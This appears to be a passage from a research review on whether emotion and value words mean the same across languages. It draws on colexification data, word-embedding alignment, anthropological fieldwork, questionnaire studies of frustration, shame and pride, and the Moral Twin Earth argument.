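Whether a shared word is evidence of shared meaning also depends on why the word is shared. The linguist Alexandre François introduced the term "colexification" in 2008 for mapping related meanings across languages. He deliberately defined it to cover any case where one form has two meanings, even unrelated ones, as with English "bear", the animal and the verb meaning "endure". Linguists still disagree about whether such accidents should count. *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (Rubehn, 2026) follows the broad definition, which requires only that the two words sound the same.

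Most accidental colexifications are easy to remove, because unrelated languages rarely share them. Researchers who use CLICS often drop any colexification that doesn't occur in at least three languages and three families. This filter works well for finding which concepts people in general see as related. It works less well for studying culture, because it also deletes any link found in only one family, and a concept peculiar to that family would show up as such a link. The networks that Jackson and colleagues built for single families avoid this problem but are more likely to include accidental links, especially ones that a whole branch of the family inherited.

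Most colexifications that recur across language families reflect related meanings. Xu and colleagues (2020) found that concepts are more likely to share a word in many languages if people readily associate them. Rubehn reports that similarities between vectors learned from colexifications correlated at up to 0.72 with human judgements of word similarity, while vectors from a standard language model that reads short definitions of the concepts reached 0.49. The colexifications included partial ones, in which the word for one concept forms part of the word for another.

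Two concepts that don't share a word may still be closely related. Karjus and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which people communicated with invented words, and participants were less willing to give two similar meanings the same word when they needed to tell them apart. Brochhagen and Boleda (2022) found that colexification is most common between concepts that are related but not so similar that listeners would confuse them. English has separate words for fear and anxiety, for instance, but that is weak evidence that English speakers see little connection between them. A missing link in an emotion network could mean that speakers think two emotions are unrelated, or that they care about the difference.

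Today's colexifications partly reflect past changes in meaning, because a word that changes its meaning usually keeps the old one alongside the new one for a time. Languages may inherit a colexification from a common ancestor or borrow it from their neighbours. Majid gives examples of both routes for emotion words: English "rue" and German *Reue* (remorse) come from the same Proto-Germanic word, while English borrowed "schadenfreude" from German. Since related languages tend to be spoken near each other, Jackson and colleagues couldn't separate inheritance from borrowing.

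Chen and Bjerva (2024), in *Patterns of Persistence and Diffusibility across the World's Languages*, tried to separate them for a wider vocabulary that included the emotion concepts from the 2019 study. They counted how often words with two meanings appear in Bible translations, which shows whether a language uses a colexification regularly or only once. Earlier work on Europe had suggested that colexifications spread through contact more than the sounds of words do, and that those involving the most stable basic words spread least. Their data contradicted both claims. This makes it harder to assume that neighbours who share an emotion word also think about the emotion in the same way today. However, the Bible data are limited because every text follows the same source.

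### Estimating pleasantness from shared words

If colexified words have related meanings, they should be about equally pleasant. Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021), in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, tested this with CLICS and with two networks built from online dictionaries. In the dictionary networks, two English words are linked if some other language translates both with one word. Di Natale and colleagues estimated each English word's valence (pleasantness) by averaging the ratings of the words linked to it, giving more weight to links found in more languages. They compared these estimates with English speakers' own ratings.

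The correlations were between 0.69 and 0.79 for valence and between 0.48 and 0.72 for arousal, depending on the network and the set of ratings. When the researchers hid a quarter of the rated words and estimated them from the rest, the correlations for valence were still 0.65 to 0.75. When they shuffled the links or the estimates at random, the correlations were close to zero. *Colexifications for Bootstrapping Cross-lingual Datasets* (Chen and Bjerva, 2023) used a different network, which covers 142 languages, and also found that concepts are more likely to share a word if they are close in emotional tone.

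These results support the idea that valence is largely shared across languages, and a high cosine between two languages' pride directions would mostly reflect that shared valence too. They are weaker evidence about whether finer meanings are shared. Grief, regret and anxiety are all unpleasant, so a network that linked grief to regret and one that linked it to anxiety could give similar estimates of grief's valence.

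All the ratings came from English speakers, and the method failed for the word "proud". English speakers rated it 0.906 on a scale from 0 to 1. The words linked to it in one of the dictionary networks included "presumptuous", "pretentious" and "arrogant", and the resulting estimate was 0.223. Di Natale and colleagues interpret the gap as reflecting a cultural norm, because English speakers regard being proud as good and raters who speak other languages might not.

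This is a serious concern for a direction built from proud/ashamed. With Laurent and colleagues' cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2, the English rating of 0.906 would put every translation of "proud" on the positive side, while the estimate from shared words would very nearly put the word on the negative side. Neither number measures how speakers of any particular language feel about their word, since the estimate is itself an average of English ratings. But the estimate suggests that some translations of "proud" also mean "arrogant", and that a researcher should check which ones before adding them to a list.

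English labels also caused simpler errors. CLICS distinguishes "kind" meaning "sort" from the adjective, but the rating dictionaries don't, so a concept with no emotional content received the high rating that people give to kindness. Di Natale and colleagues found few such mistakes when they checked the matches by hand.

### Newer databases and value concepts

CLICS has grown quickly. According to the Max Planck Institute, it covered only about 300 languages four years before the emotion study. Much of the growth comes from standardising existing word lists so that computers can compare them. Researchers can now extract colexifications automatically from Lexibank, a large collection of such lists.

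Rubehn reports that the fourth version of CLICS contains 1,725 concepts and 103,124 links. Researchers have used 4,228 links from the previous version, but only after filtering for links found in at least three languages and three families. Each link in the new version appears in fewer than two families on average (177,478 occurrences in total, counting each family once). Many of the links could therefore be accidents, errors or local peculiarities, and researchers still have to decide which ones to trust.

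A companion database, CLIPS, records partial colexifications for 1,517 concepts. In Tongan, *mata* means both "eye" and "face", and *lau-mata* means "eyelid". Tongan alone doesn't show whether speakers built *lau-mata* from "eye" or from "face", but across many languages the word for "eye" appears in such compounds much more often. Partial colexifications seem to reflect different relations from full ones. Recent work that Rubehn cites finds them more often between concepts that occur in the same contexts, where using one word for both could cause confusion. Partial colexifications could therefore reveal some close relationships between emotions that full colexification misses.

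The evidence on value words is much weaker. The 24 concepts in the emotion study include "proud" and "bad", but the study is not about fairness, loyalty or honour, and nobody appears to have published a count of the value concepts in CLICS or Lexibank. The number is probably small, because the word lists come mostly from work on basic vocabulary, for which linguists need words that nearly every language has, such as those for water or the eye. We therefore can't assume that a finding about emotion words in CLICS also holds for value words.

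Rubehn's model could produce a vector for a value concept that the database lacks, because it needs only a short definition. But the definition would be in English, and an existing language model would convert it into numbers before the colexification data had any influence. The resulting vector could help trace the history of words, but it would be circular to use it as evidence about whether "fairness" means the same thing in other languages.

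### Comparing how people use words

Two words can share all their dictionary senses and still differ in how people use them. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared how words for 1,010 concepts are used in 41 languages from ten families. They used static word embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia to test whether a word and its translation have the same neighbours.

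Thompson and colleagues calculated the "alignment" of translation pairs, such as English "beautiful" and French *beau*, by comparing how close each word is to its neighbours in the two languages. Among words with translations in both languages, the closest neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (cosine 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The cosines between *beau* and the French translations of those words are only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. Thompson and colleagues calculated the correlation between the English and French cosines for the 100 nearest neighbours of "beautiful". They then repeated the calculation with the nearest neighbours of *beau*, which include the words for "brother" and "father", probably because French terms for in-laws contain *beau*, as in *beau-frère*. The alignment of the pair is the average of the two correlations.

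Unlike a cosine between directions from two languages, this method takes cosines only between words in the same language, so it doesn't matter that French and English vectors occupy different regions of a model's space. An alignment still needs a baseline, as cosines between directions do. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using embeddings trained on two different collections of text, the average alignment was only 0.53. An alignment of 0.4 between two languages is therefore about three-quarters of the same-language baseline.

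The alignment measure also correlated with people's ratings of how similar translations are, at 0.33 for Dutch and English and 0.29 for Japanese and English. Averaging over topics raised the Dutch–English correlation to 0.60. The measure is thus more reliable for comparing groups of words than for deciding whether a particular pair means the same thing.

Words for numbers, times and family members aligned best, at up to 0.84. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to the structure of those vocabularies, because "five" and "ten" are related in much the same way in any two cultures that count in tens. "Emotions and values" came seventh from the bottom of 21 topics, just above clothing and just below social and political relations. "Sad" had an alignment of 0.32, compared with 0.12 for "feather" and "branch". Emotion words are less consistent than numbers, but this ranking is not evidence that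 they are uniquely hard to translate. The topic combines emotions with values, so there is no separate result for value words.

The position of emotions seems fairly robust. *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages* (2018), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, used 55 languages and a slightly different measure, and emotions were again among the more variable topics. Food was near the bottom in that analysis but in the upper half in 2020, so the ranking of other topics depends a good deal on the method.

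Thompson and colleagues then compared word alignment with cultural similarity, measured on 92 traits such as marriage customs and forms of political organisation. Languages whose speakers had more similar cultures had better-aligned words, even after allowing for distance and shared ancestry. The link was strongest for food and drink, with a correlation of 0.29, and among the weakest for emotion, where it was not statistically significant. This weakens the case for reading the low alignment of emotion words as evidence of cultural difference. Noise in the embeddings could explain some of the low alignment, or the relevant cultural differences may be ones that anthropologists' records of marriage and farming don't capture.

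Studies also disagree about whether abstract words, which include most value words, match less well across languages than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a word's concreteness and how well it aligns. Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages. They also found that relationships between words within a topic are more similar across languages than relationships between topics. If that applies to values, "fair" and "just" might be close together in every language, while their connection to religion or family varies. A direction built from a short list of near-synonyms and their opposites would then mostly measure the relationships that are similar across languages.

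Thompson and colleagues built a second alignment measure from the colexification data in CLICS. It explained less than a sixth as much of the variation in the Dutch–English ratings as word use did, and it was not significantly related to cultural similarity. They suggest that this is because colexification records whether a word *can* have a sense, but not how often people use that sense. For example, two languages may each have a word that can mean "proud" or "arrogant", but speakers of one may use it mainly as praise and speakers of the other mainly as criticism.

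The word-use study covers far fewer cultures than CLICS because its translations came from a database of languages of northern Eurasia. It also relied on Wikipedia, an unusual source for how people talk about emotions such as sadness. The main findings held, however, when Thompson and colleagues used film subtitles instead. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (2024) proposes measures that take a word's context into account and, after testing 16 languages, finds a lot of room for improvement.

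Word-use data can also miss differences in how people feel about a word and its translation. Thompson and colleagues mention that English speakers rate "impressed" as clearly positive, while Italians rate its usual translation, *impressionato*, as more negative. Embeddings may miss this difference because positive and negative words often occur in similar contexts. A dictionary that copies the English ratings into Italian would miss it too.

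## Fieldwork and native-speaker studies of emotion words

Word lists can show that Persian has one word for both grief and regret, but learning what Persian speakers mean by it takes conversation, observation or questionnaires. Anthropologists, linguists and psychologists have used all three to study emotion words. Their evidence covers far fewer languages than CLICS, but in much more detail. It suggests that translated emotion words often share a core meaning but apply to different situations or are associated with different behaviour.

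### Ifaluk, Luzon and Tahiti

In the late 1970s the anthropologist Catherine Lutz lived on Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll with 430 people and almost no physical violence. *Situation Based Emotion Frames And The Cultural Construction of Emotions* (Lutz, 1981) describes the Ifaluk word *song*, which she translates as "justified anger". People typically feel *song* when someone else has violated a rule or value of the group. Islanders told her they felt it when they heard false gossip about themselves, when someone refused them a thing they had a right to ask for, or when a pig ate food they had just made. They could also feel it without losing anything, as when someone broke the taboo against walking upright in front of the men's house.

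"Anger" is a poor translation of *song* because Americans also get angry when nobody has done anything wrong. Lutz cites the psychologist Carroll Izard, who described anger as a response to being kept from something one intensely wants, whether by a physical barrier, a regulation or one's own inability. On Ifaluk, regulations are part of the moral order, and a separate word, *ngush*, describes the state of having to follow a valid rule that gets in one's way. According to Peaceful Societies, a website on societies with little violence, the islanders have other words for annoyance at sickness and at small recurring irritations. Someone who says they feel *song* is therefore accusing another person. *Morality, Domination and Understandings of "Justifiable Anger" among the Ifaluk* (Lutz, 1990) describes how news of a person's *song* reaches the offender through gossip, which helps to keep the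 peace.

Lutz also claims more broadly that Ifaluk speakers define emotions by situations, while English speakers define them by bodily reactions. When she asked islanders to sort cards of emotion words, they usually explained their piles by the situations that produce the emotions. For English, she relied on a study by Joel Davitz in which 72% of 50 Americans ticked a statement that their blood pressure goes up when they are angry. But Davitz had asked people to describe their experience of each emotion, which invites answers about the body, so the two sets of answers aren't fully comparable. Her findings about what *song* covers don't depend on this comparison.

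Lutz's book *Unnatural Emotions* also discusses *fago*, which she glosses as "compassion/love/sadness". Islanders feel *fago* for someone who is ill, bereaved or about to leave the island, and it moves them to look after that person. "Sadness" leaves out this care, and "love" doesn't imply that the other person is in need. If a translator used *fago* for both "love" and "sadness", it would cancel out of a direction built from pleasant and unpleasant words, like the Austronesian words for pity and love.

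Michelle Rosaldo worked among the Ilongot of northern Luzon in the Philippines, who had practised headhunting within living memory. Her book *Knowledge and Passion* (1980) is largely about *liget*. The Ilongot used this word for anger at an insult and for the energy people put into gardening, hunting and courtship. Envy of other people's success could stir it up. Young men's *liget* drove them to take heads, and people admired it when it had a purpose and feared it when it had none. A translator could reasonably choose *liget* for "anger", but a dictionary that copied the English word's valence rating would then list *liget* as plainly negative, which is not how the Ilongot saw it.

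The psychiatrist and anthropologist Robert Levy, who worked in Tahiti and nearby islands in the 1960s, found that Tahitians had no clear word for ordinary sadness or loneliness. They had words for severe grief and lamentation, and dozens for kinds of anger, although they seldom displayed anger. People who had suffered a loss told Levy that they felt heavy, tired or troubled, and often blamed illness or a spirit. Levy thought they were sad, and described sadness as "hypocognised" in Tahiti, meaning that the culture gave people few ways to recognise or talk about it. A happy/sad word list translated into Tahitian would have to use words for heaviness or fatigue in place of "sad", so the resulting direction would partly represent tiredness.

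Each of these accounts comes from one or two outsiders in a small community, and nobody can go back to check it against the same speakers. The fieldworkers also had to describe what they saw in English. But they heard the words in daily use for months, and noticed uses that a questionnaire written in advance would probably have missed, such as those involving pigs or the men's house.

### Paraphrases in simple meanings

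*MICE* (Ng, Susanto and Cambria, 2021) is a project to collect emotion words in Malay, Indonesian, Chinese and English. It cites a warning by Nick Enfield and Anna Wierzbicka that describing other languages' emotions in English makes emotions look more universal than they are, because English is not culturally neutral. For example, if we define the emotion word *song* as a kind of anger, we have already decided that anger is the general category and *song* the special case.

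Wierzbicka and the linguist Cliff Goddard developed the Natural Semantic Metalanguage to try to avoid this. It has about 65 simple meanings, or "semantic primes", including "someone", "good", "bad", "know", "want", "think", "feel" and "happen". Wierzbicka and Goddard hold that every language can express each of them. A linguist paraphrases an emotion word using only these meanings and a basic grammar. In principle, anyone can then translate the paraphrase into any language without losing meaning, and compare two words by reading their paraphrases line by line.

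Wierzbicka's paraphrase of English "sad" describes thoughts someone might typically have. The person knows that something bad has happened, doesn't want such things to happen, and isn't planning to do anything about it because they know they can't. Someone who thinks this feels something bad, and a sad person feels something *like* this. The word "like" covers people who feel sad without knowing why, since their feeling only has to resemble that of someone with these thoughts. The bad event needn't have happened to the sad person, so someone can be sad about a stranger's death. Knowing that nothing can be done separates "sad" from "angry", where the person wants to do something.

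Russian has no single word with the same paraphrase as "sad". The usual candidates are *grust* and *pechal*, and in some contexts *toska*. In Wierzbicka's analysis, *pechal* lasts and has a definite, fairly serious cause that the person can name. *Grust* is lighter, tends to pass, and may have no particular cause. In the paraphrase of *toska*, the person also wants something good to happen, perhaps without knowing what, and knows that it can't. English speakers can use "sad" in all three cases, although for *toska* they would probably add something about longing.

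A translator putting happy/sad into Russian must choose whether "sad" means a passing mood, a response to misfortune or a kind of yearning. Using words for all three would give a direction for their average, which corresponds to no Russian word and perhaps not quite to "sad" either. The translator must also choose a part of speech. Ng and colleagues note that English speakers mostly use adjectives for emotions, whereas Russian and Polish speakers more often use verbs. A list of Russian adjectives that matches the English list might therefore leave out the verbs Russian speakers more often use for the same feelings.

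Critics of the method ask who checks the paraphrases. Jackson and colleagues describe comparisons based on semantic primitives as qualitative, and there is no agreed way to score how well a paraphrase fits. Two linguists could analyse *pechal* differently and both find supporting examples. Wierzbicka and Goddard reply that any native speaker can check a paraphrase's predictions. If *pechal* needs a known cause, Russian speakers should find it odd to say they feel *pechal* but have no idea why. This is a fair reply, but such checks would be more convincing with many speakers who didn't know which answer the theory predicted.

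It is also uncertain whether the simple meanings are universal. "Think" and "feel" are both on the list, yet Lutz reports that the Ifaluk don't distinguish emotion from thought and have no single word for either. They divide mental life into *nunuwan* and the more wilful *tip-*. Wierzbicka answers that the islanders can speak of their "insides" as good or bad, and that one sense of this expression is "feel". She and Goddard allow a prime to share its word with other meanings. But if any expression that *can* mean "feel" counts in favour of the theory, it's hard to see what evidence would count against it. Deciding whether Persian *ænduh* has one sense or two raises the same problem.

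### Rating the features of words

Psychologists have tried to replace the linguist's judgement with ratings from many speakers. The largest effort is the GRID project, whose main book is *Components of Emotional Meaning* (Fontaine, Scherer and Soriano, 2013). In the preface, Klaus Scherer traces the project to a conversation with the psychologist Nico Frijda. Both suspected that different emotion words emphasise different parts of an emotional episode. For example, "irritation" might mostly concern how a person judges an event, and "rage" how they express the emotion or what they feel like doing.

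The GRID questionnaire is a table with emotion words along one side and features along the other. Participants rate how likely each feature is when someone uses the word. The features cover how the person appraises the event, what happens in their body, how they express the emotion, what they feel inclined to do and what the feeling is like. Averaging the ratings over participants gives each word a profile, which is a list of numbers. Researchers compare words by correlating their profiles. A correlation is the cosine between two lists after subtracting each list's own mean, so this is much like comparing two directions in a language model, except that every number in a GRID profile has a known meaning.

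*The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* (Fontaine, Scherer and colleagues, 2007) studied emotion words in three languages using 144 features, with data from Geneva, Ghent, and York and Belfast. It found that four dimensions were needed to represent how the words' meanings differ. The most important was pleasantness, followed by power (how much control the person has), arousal and unpredictability. According to the GRID project's *Grid Book* summary, the later full study found the same four dimensions using 24 words and 142 features, with 34 samples from 27 countries and 23 languages.

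The GRID results are strong evidence for shared structure, and they go further than the colexification data, in which dominance, the nearest equivalent to power, added little. GRID is probably more sensitive to power because it has many features for posture, voice and inclination to act. Two words can be equally unpleasant and arousing but differ in whether the person feels able to fight back, and comparing directions only on valence and arousal would miss this difference.

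A word and its translation can have different positions on shared dimensions. The GRID project's *Theory and goals* page describes the dimensions as comparable across languages, but adds that individual words can have "highly culture-specific characteristics". Like translated word lists, the questionnaire is limited because researchers choose its features and have to translate them. A raised voice is presumably easier to translate than "sad", but the results can't show a feature missing from the questionnaire, such as *fago*'s concern for a person in need.

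### Frustration

The best-documented example of a word in a different position is "frustration". Wierzbicka called it "very characteristic of modern Anglo culture", with its emphasis on goals and plans. Spanish, French and German have words with the same origin and nearly the same spelling, which dictionaries give as the first translation. In *The meaning of 'frustration' across languages*, Soriano and Ogarkova (2025) compared the four words in four ways.

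In the first dataset, native speakers read five short scenarios meant to provoke anger, such as a computer crash before a crucial deadline, and wrote down what they would feel. English speakers mentioned frustration about as often as anger, while French, Spanish and German speakers mentioned it much less often than their main anger word. The study had only 11 English, 12 French, 17 Spanish and 17 German speakers, but earlier work supports the English result. When 317 people listed kinds of anger, frustration was the most common answer, given by about a third of them.

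The second comparison used a version of the GRID questionnaire designed for words in the same family. Speakers rated 28 anger words on 95 features, with 83 participants for Spanish, 91 for French, 44 for German and 36 for English. The profile of English "frustration" correlated at 0.75 with "angry" and 0.83 with "annoyed". French *frustration* correlated at 0.59 with *colère*. Spanish *frustración* correlated at 0.27 with *ira* and 0.42 with *rabia*, and German *Frustration* at 0.13 to 0.41 with the three main anger words. Noise lowers correlations, so it can't easily explain why English, with the smallest sample, had the highest ones.

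When Soriano and Ogarkova sorted all 28 words by similarity, the Spanish, French and German words for frustration formed a group with English "resentment". English "frustration" was grouped with the other 23 anger words. People associated the smaller group with features of low power, such as feeling weak, slumping, lowering the head and being alone. They associated the larger group with speaking loudly and fast, pushing the chest forward and blaming someone else. These are averages over each group, so English "frustration" may not have every feature of its group.

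Their third study looked at metaphors in about a thousand passages for each word. In English, the metaphors for frustration and anger had similar frequencies (a correlation of 0.92). In Spanish, people wrote about *ira* more as a fire, a force of nature or a kind of insanity, and about *frustración* more as an illness or an opponent. The last study used large collections of text to find the words with the most similar usage. For English "frustration", the closest noun was "anger". For each of the other three words, the top five included words for sadness or fear but none for anger.

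English "frustration" and its Spanish, French and German translations differ in degree, and summaries that describe the other three words as closer to sadness slightly oversimplify. In news text in all four languages, the emotion word that most often appeared in the same sentence as "frustration" or its translation was an anger word. Soriano and Ogarkova conclude that the Spanish, French and German words can refer to a low-power kind of anger, to sadness or fear, or just to a bad feeling about a blocked goal. They also stress that these are average meanings, and that in a given sentence the four words may mean exactly the same thing.

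Soriano and Ogarkova explain the difference with appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people judge events. All four words involve something blocking a goal. People tend to get angry if they think they can do something about it, and sad or afraid if they think they can't. On their account, English "frustration" came to imply that something can be done. They tentatively suggest that British and American culture encouraged this through individualism, competitiveness and dislike of power differences, as measured by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. German is a problem for this suggestion, because Germany scores about the same as Britain on the last two in Hofstede's data, yet *Frustration* had some of the lowest correlations with anger. There is much stronger evidence for the difference in meaning than for its cause.

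If a researcher averaged the directions for frustration from these four languages, English would be in the position of language D in the earlier example, and the low-power meaning would make up three quarters of the culture-specific part of the average. If most of the lists were instead translations that carried English ratings, the English meaning could make up most of that part. A translator into German also has to choose between *Frustration*, which can refer to the obstacle as well as the feeling, and the more colloquial *Frust*, which refers only to the feeling.

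English speakers also have low-power anger. Soriano, Fontaine and colleagues, in *Types of anger in Spanish and Russian*, studied speakers in Spain, Colombia, Russia and Ukraine and found the same two groups of anger words, one confrontational and one related to frustration and resentment. In English, "resentment" is in the low-power group. The languages seem to share the distinction but to put the word "frustration" in different groups.

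### Shame

There is good evidence that translations of "ashamed", from the pair proud/ashamed, differ from it in meaning. Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018), in *Shame as a Culture-Specific Emotion Concept*, compared English "shame" with Spanish *vergüenza* and with *nanakedu* in Malayalam, a language of southern India. They chose the Malayalam words by back-translation. One group of bilinguals translated the English words into Malayalam, and another group, who hadn't seen the originals, translated the Malayalam back into English. For the best translations, the second group gave the original English word 80 to 100% of the time.

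In the first study, 36 students in each of three cities (Boston, Madrid and Thiruvananthapuram) read six stories. In three, the main character did something embarrassing, such as belching in a formal meeting or ruining a violin recital. In the other three, he did something wrong, such as stealing jewellery or cheating a client. The students rated how much guilt, shame and sadness he would feel, from 0 to 7.

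| | Shame word, embarrassing stories | Shame word, moral stories | Guilt word, moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.32 | 4.92 | 5.75 |
| Spanish | 5.52 | 2.46 | 5.02 |
| Malayalam | 4.12 | 1.19 | 4.52 |

Speakers of the three languages roughly agree about embarrassment and guilt but disagree about whether a thief feels shame. The Malayalam speakers' low shame ratings don't seem to come from taking the offences more lightly, because in a separate test Malayalam raters judged the moral stories at least as immoral as English raters did (5.62 against 4.77 out of 7).

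A second study, with 40 students per language and 11 new moral stories, gave much the same result. Ratings for the shame words averaged 4.41 in English, 2.79 in Spanish and 2.05 in Malayalam. English speakers who rated guilt higher also tended to rate shame higher, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.16 for Spanish speakers and −0.11 for Malayalam speakers.

But people in Madrid might use *vergüenza* in the same sense as "shame" and expect a thief to feel less of it. To address this, Kollareth and colleagues had 39 new participants per language rate how different their experience of shame was from guilt, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 7. The averages were 1.72 in English, 3.26 in Spanish and 3.33 in Malayalam. Similar questions about sadness produced hardly any differences between the languages, so the groups weren't just using the scale differently. These ratings didn't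 depend on the stories, but the question began "When you experience shame", so the answers could reflect people's experiences as well as the meaning of the word. A direction built from text has the same ambiguity, since what people write depends on both their experiences and what their words mean.

The participants were students, most of them women, and they rated only three emotions. If the researchers had also offered "embarrassment", English speakers might have used it for the belch and kept "shame" for the theft, which would have made the difference between the languages even larger. Other work cited by Kollareth and colleagues makes it unlikely that the result is specific to these stories. Daniel Fessler found that shame in California was closer to guilt than *malu*, its usual translation, was in Bengkulu, Indonesia. In another task, Americans grouped shame with a negative emotion, while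 Indians grouped it with a positive one. The meaning of shame has also changed within English. In Old English before 950, it had more to do with low status, such as being poor or unskilled, and its link with moral standards grew in the following centuries.

The back-translation result should worry anyone who builds a translated word list, because back-translation is the usual way to check one. A Spanish speaker who sees *vergüenza* will translate it as "shame" if no better word comes to mind, even though Spanish speakers wouldn't use *vergüenza* for many of the things English speakers call shameful. Stories can introduce the same error. If a researcher translated English stories about shameful thefts into Spanish and labelled them *vergüenza*, the Spanish direction would agree well with the English one because of the label.

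### Pride

The evidence on pride is more favourable to a shared concept. *The meaning of pride across cultures*, a chapter of the GRID book by van Osch, Breugelmans and colleagues, compares the meaning of pride on broad emotion dimensions, specific aspects of pride and single questionnaire items. They found only limited variation, although they had thought pride a prime candidate for cultural differences. Most of the differences concerned how people express pride rather than how it feels. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* cites the chapter for the claim that Western speakers generally interpret pride more positively than Asian speakers do. Both could be true, but the citation alone makes pride seem less universal than van Osch and colleagues' own summary does.

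Sznycer and colleagues (2017) tested an evolutionary account of pride in 16 countries. If pride evolved to steer people towards acts that win respect, how much pride people expect to feel about an act should match how highly others would think of someone who did it. The two matched closely in every country. People in different countries also largely agreed on which acts caused pride and which impressed others.

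These results seem to conflict with the colexification estimate for "proud", which was low because some languages use the same word for "proud" and "arrogant". The studies may have measured different words. A questionnaire about pride needs one word in each language, and a translator into Spanish would presumably choose *orgullo* rather than *soberbia*. Agreement between the chosen words shows that each of these languages has a word close to English "pride", but a longer list would have to include less exact matches and might not stay close to it.

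Words for pride also vary in meaning within a single language. Soriano and Ogarkova cite studies that found differences in the meaning of *orgoglio* between northern and southern Italy, and of *orgulho* between Portugal and Brazil. A single Portuguese-language direction for pride would average over the Portuguese and Brazilian meanings, even if it were built without translation.

### Are the emotions themselves universal?

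Psychologists who defend the idea of basic emotions could accept most of these findings about words, because they think evolution gave everyone the same emotions and cultures add their own words, rules and refinements. Paul Ekman, the best-known of them, proposed that anger, disgust, contempt, surprise, fear, happiness and sadness are universal. His main evidence came from studies of facial expressions. In one from 1971, he and Wallace Friesen told short stories to Fore people in New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. They usually picked the expected one, although they didn't reliably tell fear from surprise.

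Researchers in this tradition disagree about how many basic emotions there are. Ng and colleagues contrast Ekman's seven with a later proposal of only four. On the other side of the debate, Lindquist and colleagues accept that emotions have a biological basis in neural mechanisms that regulate the body and behaviour, but argue that categories such as anger, fear, sadness and joy are "cultural artefacts" that people pass on to one another. Both sides therefore expect languages to share something, but they disagree about whether it is a few distinct emotions or only broader features like pleasantness and arousal.

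A universalist can also point out that people may have a concept without having a word for it. Levy, for example, recognised sadness in Tahitians who called it fatigue, though a critic would reply that the diagnosis was his own. Seger Breugelmans and Ype Poortinga's 2006 study of the Rarámuri of Mexico provides stronger evidence. Their language has one word for guilt and shame, but the Rarámuri still reported different reactions to situations that elsewhere evoke guilt and situations that elsewhere evoke shame. This suggests that speakers can distinguish two emotions in practice even when they use the same word for both.

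The size of an emotion vocabulary is weak evidence because published counts depend heavily on what the researcher accepts as an emotion word. These counts range from 7 words for Chewong, a language of Malaysia, to about 2,000 for English. When Ng and colleagues applied the same criteria to dictionaries of four languages, they found 554 words that name emotions in Malay, 609 in Indonesian, 665 in English and 953 in Chinese. Including words that only provoke or suggest emotions, such as insults and "cry", would have raised the English total to 8,683.

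Concept directions come from text, so directions built from translated words can differ even if emotions are universal. If everyone had the same capacity for shame and guilt, a Spanish direction built from *vergüenza* would still contain less guilt than an English one built from "shame", because Spanish and English speakers use these words for different occasions. Researchers could build matching directions in every language if emotions were universal, but they would first have to find the right words or situations, which a dictionary might not supply.

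In 1991 James Russell reviewed ethnographies, experiments with faces and studies of how similar people judge emotions to be. He found both similarities and differences in how languages and cultures categorise emotions, and proposed several hypotheses to explain this. One was that broad categories such as anger are universal and only their subdivisions vary. *Liget* and *fago* count against this hypothesis, because each spans more than one broad English category.

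Russell also hypothesized that the best examples of an emotion are the same everywhere, while the boundaries differ. The shame study fits this fairly well. Speakers of all three languages apply their shame word to a ruined recital, and English speakers also apply theirs to theft. "Frustration" fits less well, because its typical posture and behaviour differ as well as its boundary. It is closer to Russell's suggestion that an emotion word stands for a script, a typical sequence of cause, feeling and response, in which some steps are universal and others are specific to a culture. The blocked goal would be the universal step, and standing up to the obstacle would be specific to English. In the notation used earlier, universal steps belong to s and culture-specific ones to c.

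Scripts could also help researchers build better directions. Lutz proposed that translators should match emotion words by the situations in which people use them, before considering what the feeling is like. A researcher could describe the same fifty situations in each language and ask native speakers to name the emotion in their own words, much as the frustration study did with five scenarios. The stories for each direction would then come from the situations that speakers assigned to the word. Spanish speakers would probably assign the stolen jewellery to *culpa* (guilt).

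## Value words: philosophical arguments and evidence from speakers

Researchers can match emotion words by asking when speakers use them, as with "shame" and *vergüenza*. This test is less reliable for value words. If one village says eating pork is wrong and the next says it isn't, they probably mean the same thing by "wrong" and disagree about pork. So when good/bad directions from two languages differ, the cause could be a difference in meaning or in moral opinion.

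This problem is more serious for some kinds of value word than for others. Philosophers call words like "good", "wrong" and "ought" thin terms because they mainly evaluate things and describe them very little. Thick terms, such as "cruel", "honourable" and "brave", both evaluate and describe.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a well-known argument in 1992 that thin terms can keep their meaning while people apply them to different acts. Their target was a form of moral naturalism, the view that rightness is a natural property. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, naturalists need some account of how moral words come to refer to natural properties. Richard Boyd's account was causal: "right" refers to whatever property regulates how people use the word. Horgan and Timmons argue against it as follows:

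1. Suppose that the property regulating our use of "right" is maximising happiness. On Boyd's account, "right" then refers to maximising happiness.
2. Imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people are much like us. They also use a word "right" to praise acts and to decide what to do. But the property regulating their use is different, such as conformity to certain duties.
3. On Boyd's account, their word refers to conformity to those duties, so it doesn't mean what ours means.
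4. Now suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one. An Earthling says this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says it wouldn't. If their words have different meanings, both statements could be true, and the two speakers don't disagree.
5. But they plainly do seem to disagree. So Boyd's account of what "right" means is mistaken.

The argument adapts Hilary Putnam's story of a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Most people agree that "water" means something else there, and that a visitor who said "this isn't water" would not be contradicting the locals. Most people have the opposite intuition about "right": it means the same thing in both places, so the visitor and the locals can contradict each other. This suggests that the correct translation of "good" or "wrong" depends on how the word guides action, whatever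 acts people apply it to. R. M. Hare had made a similar point in 1952 with the example of a missionary who learns that some islanders use a word to commend people for collecting scalps. Hare argued that the missionary should still translate the word as "good", because the islanders use it to commend.

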